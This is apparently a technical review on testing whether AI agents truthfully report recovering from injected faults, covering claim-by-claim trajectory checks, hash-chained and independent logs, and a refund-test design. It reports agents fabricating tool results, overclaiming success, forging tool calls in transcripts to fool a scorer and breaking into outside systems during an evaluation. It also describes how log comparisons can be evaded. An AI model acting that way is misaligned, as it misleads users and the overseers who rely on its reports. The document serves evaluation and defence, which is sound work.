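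Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. OpenAI had earlier attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To counter this, it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have helped. A long but feasible review also differs from an impossible task, because the agent could finish the work and has no obvious failure to admit.

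Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with instructions to assert something it knows to be false. Smyth and colleagues measured a different problem, because they gave no agent such an instruction. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures for the Claude 5 models may not apply to its current ones.

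### When the harness causes the fabrication

Some false claims arise because the harness never ran a tool call that the model had written. In Gurram's experiment, 469 runs executed no tool call. In nearly all of them, the model had written one, but the parser, the part of the harness that interprets the model's text, accepted a final answer written alongside it.

A harness can prevent this with a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the model must stop writing and wait for the tool's result, but Gurram's harness had none. The way a model requests a tool also matters. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it could use its native tool-call format.

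The parser created the opportunity for fabrication, but the harness doesn't fully explain it. A language-model judge found a fabricated result in 272 of the 469 runs, and in some of the others the model left a placeholder where the result belonged. Fabrication rates also differed greatly between models using the same parser. When no tool had run, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 29 of 120.

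This objection is weaker for the file-review results, because those agents worked in the harnesses that customers use and had access to the record of what they had read when they wrote their reports. The four open models also shared one harness, yet their rates of misleading reports ranged from 65.0% to 85.1%.

A tester can often tell the two causes apart by saving the model's raw responses as well as the harness's list of executed calls. If a response contains a call that is missing from the list, the harness dropped it. If neither contains the call, the model reported an action without making the call.

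### Matching each claim to a call

To find false claims in a run, a tester can compare the agent's report with the trajectory, one claim at a time.

1. List each action that the agent says it completed, along with the file or record concerned and the claimed result. Include any report or log that the agent saved, but leave out plans and guesses.
2. Find the tool call that would have carried out the action, and read its result.
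3. Check the order. If the agent says that its repaired code passes the tests, the tests must have run after the last change to the code.
4. Check the content. The call must concern the right file or record, and the result must show what the agent says it showed.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.

Suppose a coding agent has to change a customer's credit limit to 8,000 dollars, and another program has locked the database. The trajectory contains four calls:

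| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `python save_limit.py` | "database is locked", exit code 1 |
| 2 | `pytest` | 12 tests passed |
| 3 | Edit `save_limit.py` to add a retry | File saved |
| 4 | `python save_limit.py` | No output, exit code 0 |

The agent reports that it added a retry, ran all 12 tests on the new version, saved the new limit and read the record back to confirm it. This report contains four claims:

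| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It added a retry | The edit at step 3 | Supported |
| It tested the new version | The only test run came before the edit | Contradicted |
| It saved the new limit | The script ended without an error, but nothing shows what it stored | Undecidable |
| It read the record back | No such call | Contradicted |

The tester can settle the undecidable claim by reading the database. If the limit is now $8,000, the agent did recover from the lock, even though two of its claims are false. The tester therefore needs to score the correctness of the result and the honesty of the report separately.

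Checking the content matters because a real command can produce real output that doesn't support the claim. In one run studied by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini had to set up a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. Its first command failed with "sudo: not found", which meant only that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder inside its home directory instead. It then displayed that folder's access rights, which were set as intended even though the folder was in the wrong place. A tester who only asks whether the agent checked the access rights would accept this as evidence.

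An agent can also use a real command to forge output. For example, `echo "12 passed"` prints those words without running a test. So the tester must check the command that produced the output, as well as any script written by the agent that the command runs.

A missing tool call contradicts an agent's claim only if the trajectory is complete. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately because some command-line programs store them elsewhere. Without those records, an agent that had delegated the reading to a subagent would seem to have lied about it. If part of the trajectory is missing, the tester should label a claim with no matching call undecidable.

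The results should also report undecidable claims separately. If 70 of 100 claims are supported, 12 contradicted and 18 undecidable, the share of false claims is between 12 and 30%, assuming the labels are right. Dropping the undecidable claims would give 15%, which looks more precise than it is.

The contradicted claims can be sorted further by what went wrong. Soni's *ToolFailBench* distinguishes agents that never call a needed tool, agents that call it but ignore the result, and agents that fabricate its output. A fixed set of rules and two language-model judges each label every run, and the majority decides. In tasks that need a tool, the tool returns values that a model would be unlikely to guess, so a correct value in the answer is good evidence that the agent used the result.

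### Searching for suspicious phrases

A quicker method is to search the agent's text for phrases such as "I ran the code". *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such a search and then checked each hit carefully. The study gave language models 436 calculation problems. The models either worked out the answer in prose or wrote a function that the researchers' program ran afterwards. The models could not run code themselves, so any claim to have run a calculation and obtained a result was made up.

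| Stage | What happened | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A program looked for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result | 26 |
| Automated review | Two annotators applied a written definition and agreed on 25 of the 26 | 10 |
| Expert review | Two experts read each full response and compared it with the code and its real output | 10 |

A response counted as a fabrication only if the model stated as fact that it had completed a run. Plans, hedged statements and hand calculations counted as honest. The annotators disagreed about one response, which Ran and colleagues did not count as a fabrication because the number it mentioned was printed in the question.

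The later stages removed 16 false alarms, but they could not add cases that the search had missed. If a model wrote "the simulation gives 4.2" and the search didn't cover that wording, nobody reviewed the response. The search also left out the models' reasoning. There were therefore at least ten fabrications, and dividing ten by the number of responses would not give a reliable rate. All ten came from smaller models, but the search may have missed runs that larger models invented.

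Gurram's rule for detecting fabricated tool results seldom raised a false alarm, but it seems to have missed many fabrications. When the rule flagged a run, a language-model judge agreed in 96.4% of cases. However, the rule flagged only 66.3% of the runs that the judge considered fabricated.

A search for invented runs also misses false statements about code that really ran. In one of Ran and colleagues' problems, GPT-5.5 had to calculate how pollution spreads from a chimney, using a particular published set of coefficients. It wrote that it had used them, but its code contained a different set. A tester can find this only by comparing the claim with the code.

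Even a careful comparison of an agent's claims with its trajectory fails if the agent can tamper with the trajectory. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of forged tool calls. Someone who checked the agents' claims against those calls could have labelled false claims as supported, so the tester also needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

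## Logs that can prove a recovery took place

An agent cannot forge entries in a log that it cannot write to, but such a log may still lack the entries that would prove a recovery. A tester has to decide before the test which records could prove one and who should write them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offers a method for this, adapted from the way professional auditors test an organisation's statements. (This is not the Zhao who studied failed coding runs.)

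### What makes a claim auditable

A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent had to follow, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditable claim might state that in every October run of a named test suite in which the injector locked the database, the agent reported the correct credit limit from a permitted source. It would also name the logs that show this. The claim "our agent is safe" includes none of these details, and "our agent recovers from database faults" includes few of them.

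The three labels for an agent's individual statements also work as verdicts on a claim about many actions:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each one followed the policy.
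- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

### One claim about emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this claim auditable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before each such email is sent, a signed-in person must approve a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant identifies the recipient and contains a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

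The agent logs its actions, the authorization server logs its grants, and the mail gateway logs its deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway. Zhao made up these records for teaching and did not run an agent.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
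| B | All three logs agree on one email, and a person approved its grant beforehand | This email followed the policy, but the claim also covers the others |
| C | The gateway delivered another email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for a third email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
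| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The confirmation in state C doesn't count as approval because the agent's own interface wrote it. In state D, the grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. Xu's trials without receipts from the injector had the same problem because nobody could tell whether the fault had fired. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, but a person could also have sent it from the same account.

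### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It is complete if it contains every event it should. In state E, the agent's log passes an integrity check but may be incomplete.

A common way to protect integrity is a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The hash of each entry is computed from its text and the hash before it:

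h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose a harness logs a run in which the customer database was locked and the agent used the morning's export instead, and that someone later changes the first entry to hide the fault. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query returned "database is locked" (edited to "5,000") | a41f | 07c2 |
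| 2 | Export opened, limit 5,000 | 93be | e810 |
| 3 | Agent reported 5,000 | 5d20 | b96a |

The edit changes all three hashes, although the second and third texts stay the same. An auditor who recomputes the chain will therefore find that it doesn't match the stored hashes. But whoever edited the log may be able to replace the stored hashes too, so another party has to keep a copy of the last hash, 5d20, called a checkpoint.

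If the agent queried the database twice but the harness logged only the first query, the hashes of the three logged entries still match. They also match if the agent never opened the export and the harness wrote entry 2 anyway. A hash chain shows only whether an entry has changed since it was written, so it cannot reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

Zhao proves the point about missing events by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the agent's log is identical in both, including its signatures, hashes and checkpoints.

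A rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict on both histories. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the first history and "supported" would be wrong for the second, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The gateway's log can be used to distinguish the two histories because it contains email c. If the server's grant log is complete and contains no grant for c, the claim is contradicted.

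A single violation is therefore enough to contradict a claim, but supporting the claim requires independent evidence that would have revealed any violation. Even this evidence is not sufficient, because an email that bypassed the gateway, for example, would leave no trace.

The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. That assumption is too generous for a fault-injection test, where the tester is looking for invented repairs, among other things. If the agent can invent entries, its log doesn't prove that a logged action took place, so the tester needs outside confirmation of failures as well as successes. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

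### An experiment with 28 false logs

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, that tested a hash chain against a harness that writes false records. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and altered the part of the program that writes the log. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that all tests had passed after the change. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

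The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the sandbox recorded which processes started and which files changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's log, treating messages found only in the ledger as omissions and those found only in the log as fabrications. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs.

These falsifications were easy to find because the researchers knew what they had changed. In two harder tests, they removed, rewrote or added one item in copies of other logs, and the program had to check each log without access to the original.

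| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second model, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third model, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The false-alarm rate in the first row is too low because the researchers wrote part of the program's list of exceptions after seeing these logs. The list covers text that a harness legitimately adds itself. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The second row is better evidence because they finalized the list before the runs.

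Reading single logs was a poor substitute for comparing logs. Of the three language models that judged single logs, the one that best distinguished altered logs from originals detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A panel of people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The comparison also revealed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, that nobody had injected. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, its logs were missing calls in 19 of 28 runs with the third model. A tester who relied on those logs could wrongly conclude that the model never tried something.

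Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the comparison rules and the ledger, and asked it to add fabrications that would go unnoticed. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. This matters for false recoveries because a forger could copy a genuine line saying that the tests passed. A stricter rule, which lets each recorded message account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

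In the experiment most relevant to fault injection, the harness changed the output of a failing test into a pass before the model or the log received it. The record of the model's traffic then contained the same false output, so comparing it with the log could not reveal the change. But the sandbox had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

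A fault injector can deliberately corrupt a tool's result before it reaches the model. A log of the model's traffic shows what the model received, but only a log from the tool's side can independently show what the tool returned.

The ledger can miss the last tool result in a run, because that result may never go back to the model and so never appear in the model's traffic. Dai and colleagues tested only tasks of at most seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest. They checked this assumption for 708 model calls against copies kept by the model's provider, and every copy matched.

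### Who captures the event

Other designs make logs harder to alter, but each still depends on some program or service to capture events correctly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes an eight-field entry for each action. Separate fields record the action the model proposed, the command that ran and its effects. This would help a tester find calls that a harness dropped, because the entry would contain a proposal but no execution. The other fields cover policy checks, human approval, the information used, software versions and delegation between agents.

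The recorder stores each entry's hash in the next entry, groups entries into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, so the operator cannot replace the whole log undetected. In a test of tampering at ten positions in a log, the chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a hash for each batch detected these changes too. Publishing the batch hashes also exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

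Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim to record every action. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and once an attacker controls the machine, nobody can trust later entries. Their tests of altered logs used artificial events.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) addresses completeness more directly. It proposes that researchers submit records they cannot later alter or deny. Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, observes a program as it runs and sends a hash of the record to an outside service, which signs the hash with a key the researcher never holds.

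K-Veritas adds a recording hook to each agent's tool interface. The hook writes an entry before any action of a listed type takes effect, so no such action can go unrecorded. This guarantee holds only if nothing can bypass the hook and the list covers the right actions. This entry can't include the tool's result, so a tester also needs an entry written after the call returns.

The outside service sees only hashes, so its signature doesn't show that the hook recorded the right event. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a compromised operating system can feed false information to their observer. Their software also registers every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, which helps testers because a developer could otherwise run a fault test ten times and publish only the one success. Runs made without the observer would still go unregistered.

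The design in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also requires trust in the programs that run the agent and record its observations. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime signs a receipt for each call. These receipts help match the agent's statements to its calls, but the runtime is still their only writer.

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with the time, the status, and hashes of the input and output, so neither the agent nor its operator can forge one. If the agent makes no call, there is no receipt. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt. Commercial services have little reason to issue receipts today, but this matters less in a fault test because the tester often runs the services.

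### Four records for a fault test

A fault-injection test needs four records. They are useful as independent evidence only if different programs write them.

| Record | Writer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Injector's log | The injector | Whether the fault fired and what it changed |
| Tool service's log | The database, file store or web service | Which calls arrived, what they did and what the service returned |
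| Agent's trajectory | The harness | What the model received, requested and reported |
| Snapshot of the final state | A script run by the tester | What the files and databases contain after the run |

The injector should run as a separate process, with credentials that the harness cannot read. In Dai and colleagues' first setup, the harness inherited the ledger's password and could have added entries under the sandbox's name. No harness did so, but the researchers later gave each writer its own account, which could add entries but not change them. If the injector has to run inside the harness, the tester must rely more on the tool service's log.

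The tester also needs common fields to link the records:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Keeps runs apart and shows whether any are missing |
| Call identifier and attempt number | Link the same call across the logs and distinguish retries |
| Tool and exact arguments | Show which file or database record the call concerned |
| Result before injection | Shows what the tool returned |
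| Result after injection | Shows what the model should have received |
| Fault type and whether it fired | Explain expected differences between the logs |
| Time and sequence number | Establish the order of events, even if two machines' clocks disagree |
| Versions of the model, harness, tools, injector and task | Show whether two runs are comparable |

The tool service has access only to the original result, and the harness only to the altered one. The injector has access to both, so it has to log both. It can also assign the call identifier and pass it to the service.

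### Reconciliation in both directions

To reconcile the records, the tester checks whether each call in the trajectory appears in the outside logs, then whether each event in the outside logs appears in the trajectory. The made-up run below shows why both checks are necessary. The agent has to report a customer's credit limit while the database is locked.

| Call | Trajectory | Injector's log | Tool services' logs |
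|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Query returned "database is locked" | Blocked the query and returned this error | No entry |
| c2 | Export opened, limit 5,000 | Passed on unchanged | Export opened, limit 5,000 |
| c3 | Query repeated, limit 5,000 | No entry | No entry |
| None | No entry | No entry | Credit limit changed to 6,000 |

The first call does not appear in the database's log because the injector blocked the query, and the injector's log records this. If the injector had corrupted the result instead, the database's log would contain the original value and the trajectory would contain the altered one. A program that treated every difference between the trajectory and the database's log as tampering would flag every successful injection.

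Checking the trajectory against the outside logs shows that c3 has no matching entry. If those logs are complete, someone may have invented the call; otherwise, the tester can't tell whether it took place. Before the test, the tester can check the logs by sending a few known calls through every route to the database, including the shell, and confirming that each one appears.

Searching in the other direction reveals the change to 6,000, which is missing from the trajectory. The harness may have failed to log the agent's action, or a person or another run may have made the change using the same account, as in Zhao's state E. Giving each run its own account and copy of the database removes this doubt.

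The tester can also compare the service's log with snapshots of the state from before and after the run. Every logged write should have had its effect on the final state, and every change between the snapshots should have a logged write. A write with no effect exposes an update that the service reported but never stored, while a change with no logged write exposes one that bypassed the service. The script should take the final snapshot from a read-only account after all of the agent's processes have stopped.

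### What Article 12 requires

Companies may have to keep logs anyway. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this requirement applies to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

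Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it also does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore keep the logs Article 12 requires and still be unable to prove that its agent recovered from a fault. European and international standards bodies are working on more detailed logging standards, which were still unfinished in September 2026.

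### Costs and private data

The computing overhead is modest. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. At that size, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. Dai and colleagues' ledger was 2.78 times as large as the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept every version. Each log format also needed its own comparison rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, which someone has to update when the format changes.

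Private data are a bigger problem, because a credit limit stored in one database may now be copied into four more records. Using invented customers avoids this in tests, but not in logs from real operations. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed for the verdict in the independent record, and limiting who can read it and for how long.

A log that stores hashes instead of values can still reveal those values. If credit limits are multiples of 100 dollars up to 100,000, an outsider can hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the tester must keep that value to check the hash later. Comparing hashes also can't tell the tester how far apart two results are, so an error of one dollar looks the same as an error of thousands.

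Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. The operator can also erase private data without breaking the hash chain by destroying the keys, including the batch key from which the others derive. Destroying the keys makes it impossible to check the erased content again, and the researchers don't claim that it always satisfies European data-protection law.

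Recording less also reduces costs and exposure. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests protecting important events, such as external tool calls and human approvals, individually, and batching routine messages or keeping them only locally. In a fault test, the tester should at least record every call that could supply the missing result or change the final state. If the outside logs omit some of these calls, the tester cannot use reconciliation to tell an invented call from a real one that went unrecorded.

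## What the cases share, where they differ, and a test built from them

Researchers injected faults in only four of the eight main cases. The other four concern program code, a working system, ordinary coding runs and invented audit records. All eight contain something that could be mistaken for success.

| Case | What failed | What looked like recovery | What exposed it | What the method misses |
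|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | A simulated service returned an error or a wrong value | The same end state as in a clean run | A separate check of whether the agent noticed | Wrong values that the agent only reports, and faults it notices silently |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A real file, database or server failed or returned part of its data | A definite figure based on half a table | An answer key | Lucky guesses |
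| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | A tool returned nothing usable, often with the status "ok" | A specific value, or a refusal that cited a rule | A judge that saw the tool's result and description | What agents do when another route exists |
| He and colleagues | A tool discarded an update or returned a wrong value | The agent's confirmation to the customer | An authoritative record, and the step at which the agent saw it | Whether anyone undid the consequences |
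| Parris | An operation inside generated code | A function that returned "ok" | A scan for suspicious code | Whether the faulty lines ever run |
| *When Errors Become Narratives* | Scheduled jobs, and the programs that checked them | A passing audit or a fluent digest | A user reading the output, or sabotage of a check | Failures that nobody has noticed yet |
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's own work on a terminal task | A success claim with made-up evidence | Tests of the final state, and annotation of each step | How agents respond to a known, controlled fault |
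| Zhao | An email went out without a valid approval | A confirmation in the agent's chat window | The logs of the mail gateway and authorization server | Actions that bypass every outside log |

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu separates the trigger of an incident, such as a malformed character, from the amplifier that spreads the error and the concealer that hides it. A fault injector supplies the trigger. The triggers in the table vary widely, but the concealers recur. Often a success status hides the failure, or the agent itself writes the evidence that it succeeded. Adding another kind of explicit error to a test therefore gains little, and Kraishan's agents noticed three quite different explicit errors at almost the same rate. A tester probably learns more by hiding one fault in several ways.

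The headline fabrication rates can't be used to rank the cases, because the studies use different denominators and define fabrication differently. Kaynar and colleagues report fabrication in 17.3% of runs with a fault set up, while Zhao and colleagues report it in 26% of failed runs. As a share of failed runs, the rate is higher in Kaynar and colleagues' study, at 32% compared with 26%. As a share of all runs, it is about 17% in both, if no successful coding run contained a fabrication.

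### Does fabrication come early or late?

Kaynar and colleagues found most fabrication in runs where the agent had retried a failing call at most once. Zhao and colleagues found that fabrication usually began when a coding run became unrecoverable. The agents in the first study seem not to have noticed a problem, while those in the second seem to have run out of options.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define fabrication. For Kaynar and colleagues, an agent that adds up half a table and reports the sum has fabricated an answer. Zhao and colleagues count only claims of success backed by fake evidence. They would probably classify the half-table sum by its cause, as a false premise (an assumption that the agent didn't verify). False premises made up 30.7% of the decisive errors in their failed runs, and misread output another 4.4%. Zhao and colleagues would therefore count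 many of Kaynar's fabrications as the error that starts a failure rather than the false claim that ends it.

The studies also measure time differently. A coding run can reach lock-in, the point where it becomes unrecoverable, without a single retry. Suppose the truncated revenue table arrives at step 3 and the agent reports the wrong total at step 6 without retrying. Because the agent never corrects the error, an annotator could place lock-in at step 3, three steps before the false answer. This run fits both findings. Such runs may be common, because in the coding study the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap.

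The choice of denominator doesn't explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues looked for fabrication only in failed runs. Applying the same restriction to Kaynar and colleagues' retry table makes its pattern stronger, with fabrications accounting for 38% of failed runs with at most one retry and 8% of those with three or more. Leaving out truncated data, which never visibly fails, lowers the 38% to about 28%.

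Permission denials and rejected logins are more informative, because an agent can hardly mistake them for data. After these faults, agents fabricated answers in 11 to 15% of runs, however many times they had retried. Permission denials were nearly impossible to recover from in this testbed, but only 16% of the failures after a denial were fabrications, compared with 63% after truncated data.

The coding agents' 26% is still unexplained. It is higher than the 16%, even though the coding study used the narrower definition. The tasks may account for the difference. An agent that cannot read a file can say so in one sentence, but a terminal task requires working files, and the failed coding runs had a median length of 27 steps. An agent might be more inclined to hand something over after that much work. The models and harnesses also differed, and neither study varied task length alone.

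It is also unclear how many of the coding agents recognized their failure before they fabricated. Zhao and colleagues labelled whether each agent acknowledged that its run had gone wrong, so splitting the fabrications by that label would be an easy next step.

### Does reasoning protect against faults?

When Kaynar and colleagues made agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But the reasoning models Kraishan tested noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning helps an agent catch bad data.

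But Kraishan had no condition without reasoning. Kraishan told every agent to work step by step, so the instruct models could reason in their visible replies. The reasoning models also had a separate thinking phase of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Kraishan therefore tested the effect of adding a thinking phase, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Both results could hold if a little written reasoning helps and a further phase adds nothing.

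Kaynar and colleagues also kept the model the same, whereas the sibling models Kraishan compared may differ in their training. Judging by the names, the Claude pair is one model with thinking switched on and off, which makes it the closest match to Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. The pair's gap was small (6.2 points) and not robust. Separately, the DeepSeek reasoning model wrote some tool calls as ordinary text, on average in 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran.

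The studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, while Kraishan's judge checked what the agent wrote after the fault for signs that it had noticed, so noticing the fault without showing it in writing didn't count.

Neither study found an effect on the outcome they come closest to sharing. The share of correct answers hardly changed when Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery between Kraishan's reasoning models and their siblings runs from 9.3 points less to 4.5 points more. Removing the reasoning mainly turned honest failures into fabrications, and Kraishan's recovery score doesn't distinguish between the two.

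Agents noticing faults without saying so may not explain the whole gap. The Qwen reasoning model, which had the largest gap, changed its next action after 92.6% of faults, compared with 74.8% for its sibling. That result fits either an agent that noticed the fault and said nothing or one that carried on unaware.

A direct test would run the same model with thinking on and with it off, keep reasoning out of the visible replies in both conditions, and grade the final answers. The tester should also check whether the agent's behaviour shows that it noticed the fault, for example by fetching the value again. Reading the thinking text isn't enough, because earlier work that Kraishan cites found that reasoning models mention what influenced them only part of the time.

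### A refund that may already have gone through

The example from here on is invented. A shop's support agent has to refund a customer 40 dollars. In each run, the tester makes the refund tool time out once. In some runs the injector blocks the request before the refund service posts the payment, and in others it lets the payment post but withholds the reply. The agent gets the same timeout message either way, so it must check whether the refund went through before it retries.

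| What the agent does after the timeout | Timeout before posting | Timeout after posting |
|---|---|---|
| Always retries | Paid once | Paid twice |
| Never retries and reports success | Not paid | Paid once |
| Looks, and retries only if there is no refund | Paid once | Paid once |

If every timeout came before posting, an agent that always retries would get a perfect score. If half came before posting and half after, always retrying and never retrying would each leave the customer with the right amount in half the runs.

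These two habits are useful as baselines. Zhao recommends comparing any evaluation score with that of a trivial rule. In one benchmark for spotting agents with excessive permissions, a set of rules based on security guidance had an F1 of 0.654, only slightly above the 0.601 achieved by flagging every agent.

### The test in order

1. State the claim. Before any run, the tester writes down what counts as a recovery, which records decide it and who writes them. Here the fault must have fired, and the service must show exactly one refund of 40 dollars to the right customer. Its log must also show that the agent looked up the refund after the timeout and before it retried or reported. This last condition excludes an agent that never looks and happens to be right. The claim should also specify whether the tool accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated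 request and pay only once. With such a key, a blind retry does no harm, so the test would say little about the agent's care. One of Parris's 15 checks looks for code that retries writes without a safeguard of this kind.

2. Run clean baselines. The agent does the same tasks several times with a working refund tool. Injecting a fault only after a clean success, as He and colleagues did, has the drawback of removing hard tasks. For the fault that changed an ordered item, each model qualified for only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. A tester who uses this rule should report how many tasks it removed.

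3. Confirm that the fault fired. For each run, the injector logs whether it caused the timeout and whether the service had already posted the refund.

4. Force the exception path. If the agent calls the refund tool through a script, the tester also triggers the timeout inside the script and reads its exit status. *When Errors Become Narratives* shows why ordinary tests are not enough. An automatic tool added a line to eight job scripts but left out an import that the line needed. The line raised an error in all eight, a guard caught it, and the scripts skipped the validation that the change should have added. Every test and syntax check passed.

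5. Compare the final state. The tester counts the payments in the service's ledger, because a status of "refunded" can look the same after one payment or two. It is best to wait until no delayed request can still arrive, since a request that timed out may go through later. If the agent pays twice and then recovers the second payment, it has repaired a mistake that it failed to prevent, and the results should show this separately.

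6. Match the report to the records. The tester looks for each lookup and payment that the agent describes in the service's log, and then for each logged event in the trajectory. The agent's tone is no guide to which claims need checking. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, only one of 5,111 responses gave a value together with a warning that it might be unreliable.

7. Sabotage the grader. Before grading the real runs, the tester gives the grader made-up ones with known verdicts, including a double payment, a missing refund and an invented lookup. The tester should also take evidence away. Zhao proposes deleting records, or shortening a log and signing it again, to see whether the verdict correctly changes to undecidable. A grader that still reports a recovery after losing the service's log is guessing.

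8. Publish every denominator. Zhao and colleagues report that their design allowed 5,040 runs, that 3,843 finished, and that 1,794 remained after they restricted the analysis to 89 tasks. Readers can therefore see how many runs crashed or dropped out. Counts matter for unanswered runs too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* keeps runs without any answer in the total, which lowers the rate of dishonest answers because such a run cannot contain one.

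### Counting the refund runs

The tester schedules 100 runs, and the fault fires in 90. The agent claims to have recovered in 72 of these.

| Agent's report | What the records show | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | One refund, with a lookup before any retry or report | 54 |
| Recovered | Two refunds | 9 |
| Recovered | No refund, because a script suppressed the error | 5 |
| Recovered | The repair it describes never reached the service | 4 |
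| Could not complete the refund | Honest failure | 15 |
| No clear report | Undecidable, because the service's log is missing | 3 |
| Total | | 90 |

The claimed and verified recovery rates use the same denominator:

claimed rate = 72 / 90 = 80%

verified rate = 54 / 90 = 60%

If the agent had in fact recovered in all three undecidable runs, the rate would be

(54 + 3) / 90 = 63.3%

The verified rate is therefore 60%, and the true rate for these runs is at most 63.3%. Dropping the undecidable runs would give 54 / 87, or 62.1%, and hide that evidence is missing. Parris recommends treating an unknown result on a critical check as a failure until a person has verified it, which gives 60%.

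The ten runs without a fault could also distort the result. If the agent paid the refund correctly in all ten and the tester counted them as recoveries, the recovery rate would be 64/100, or 64%. Without those ten runs, the rate would be only 63.3% even if every undecidable run had been a recovery.

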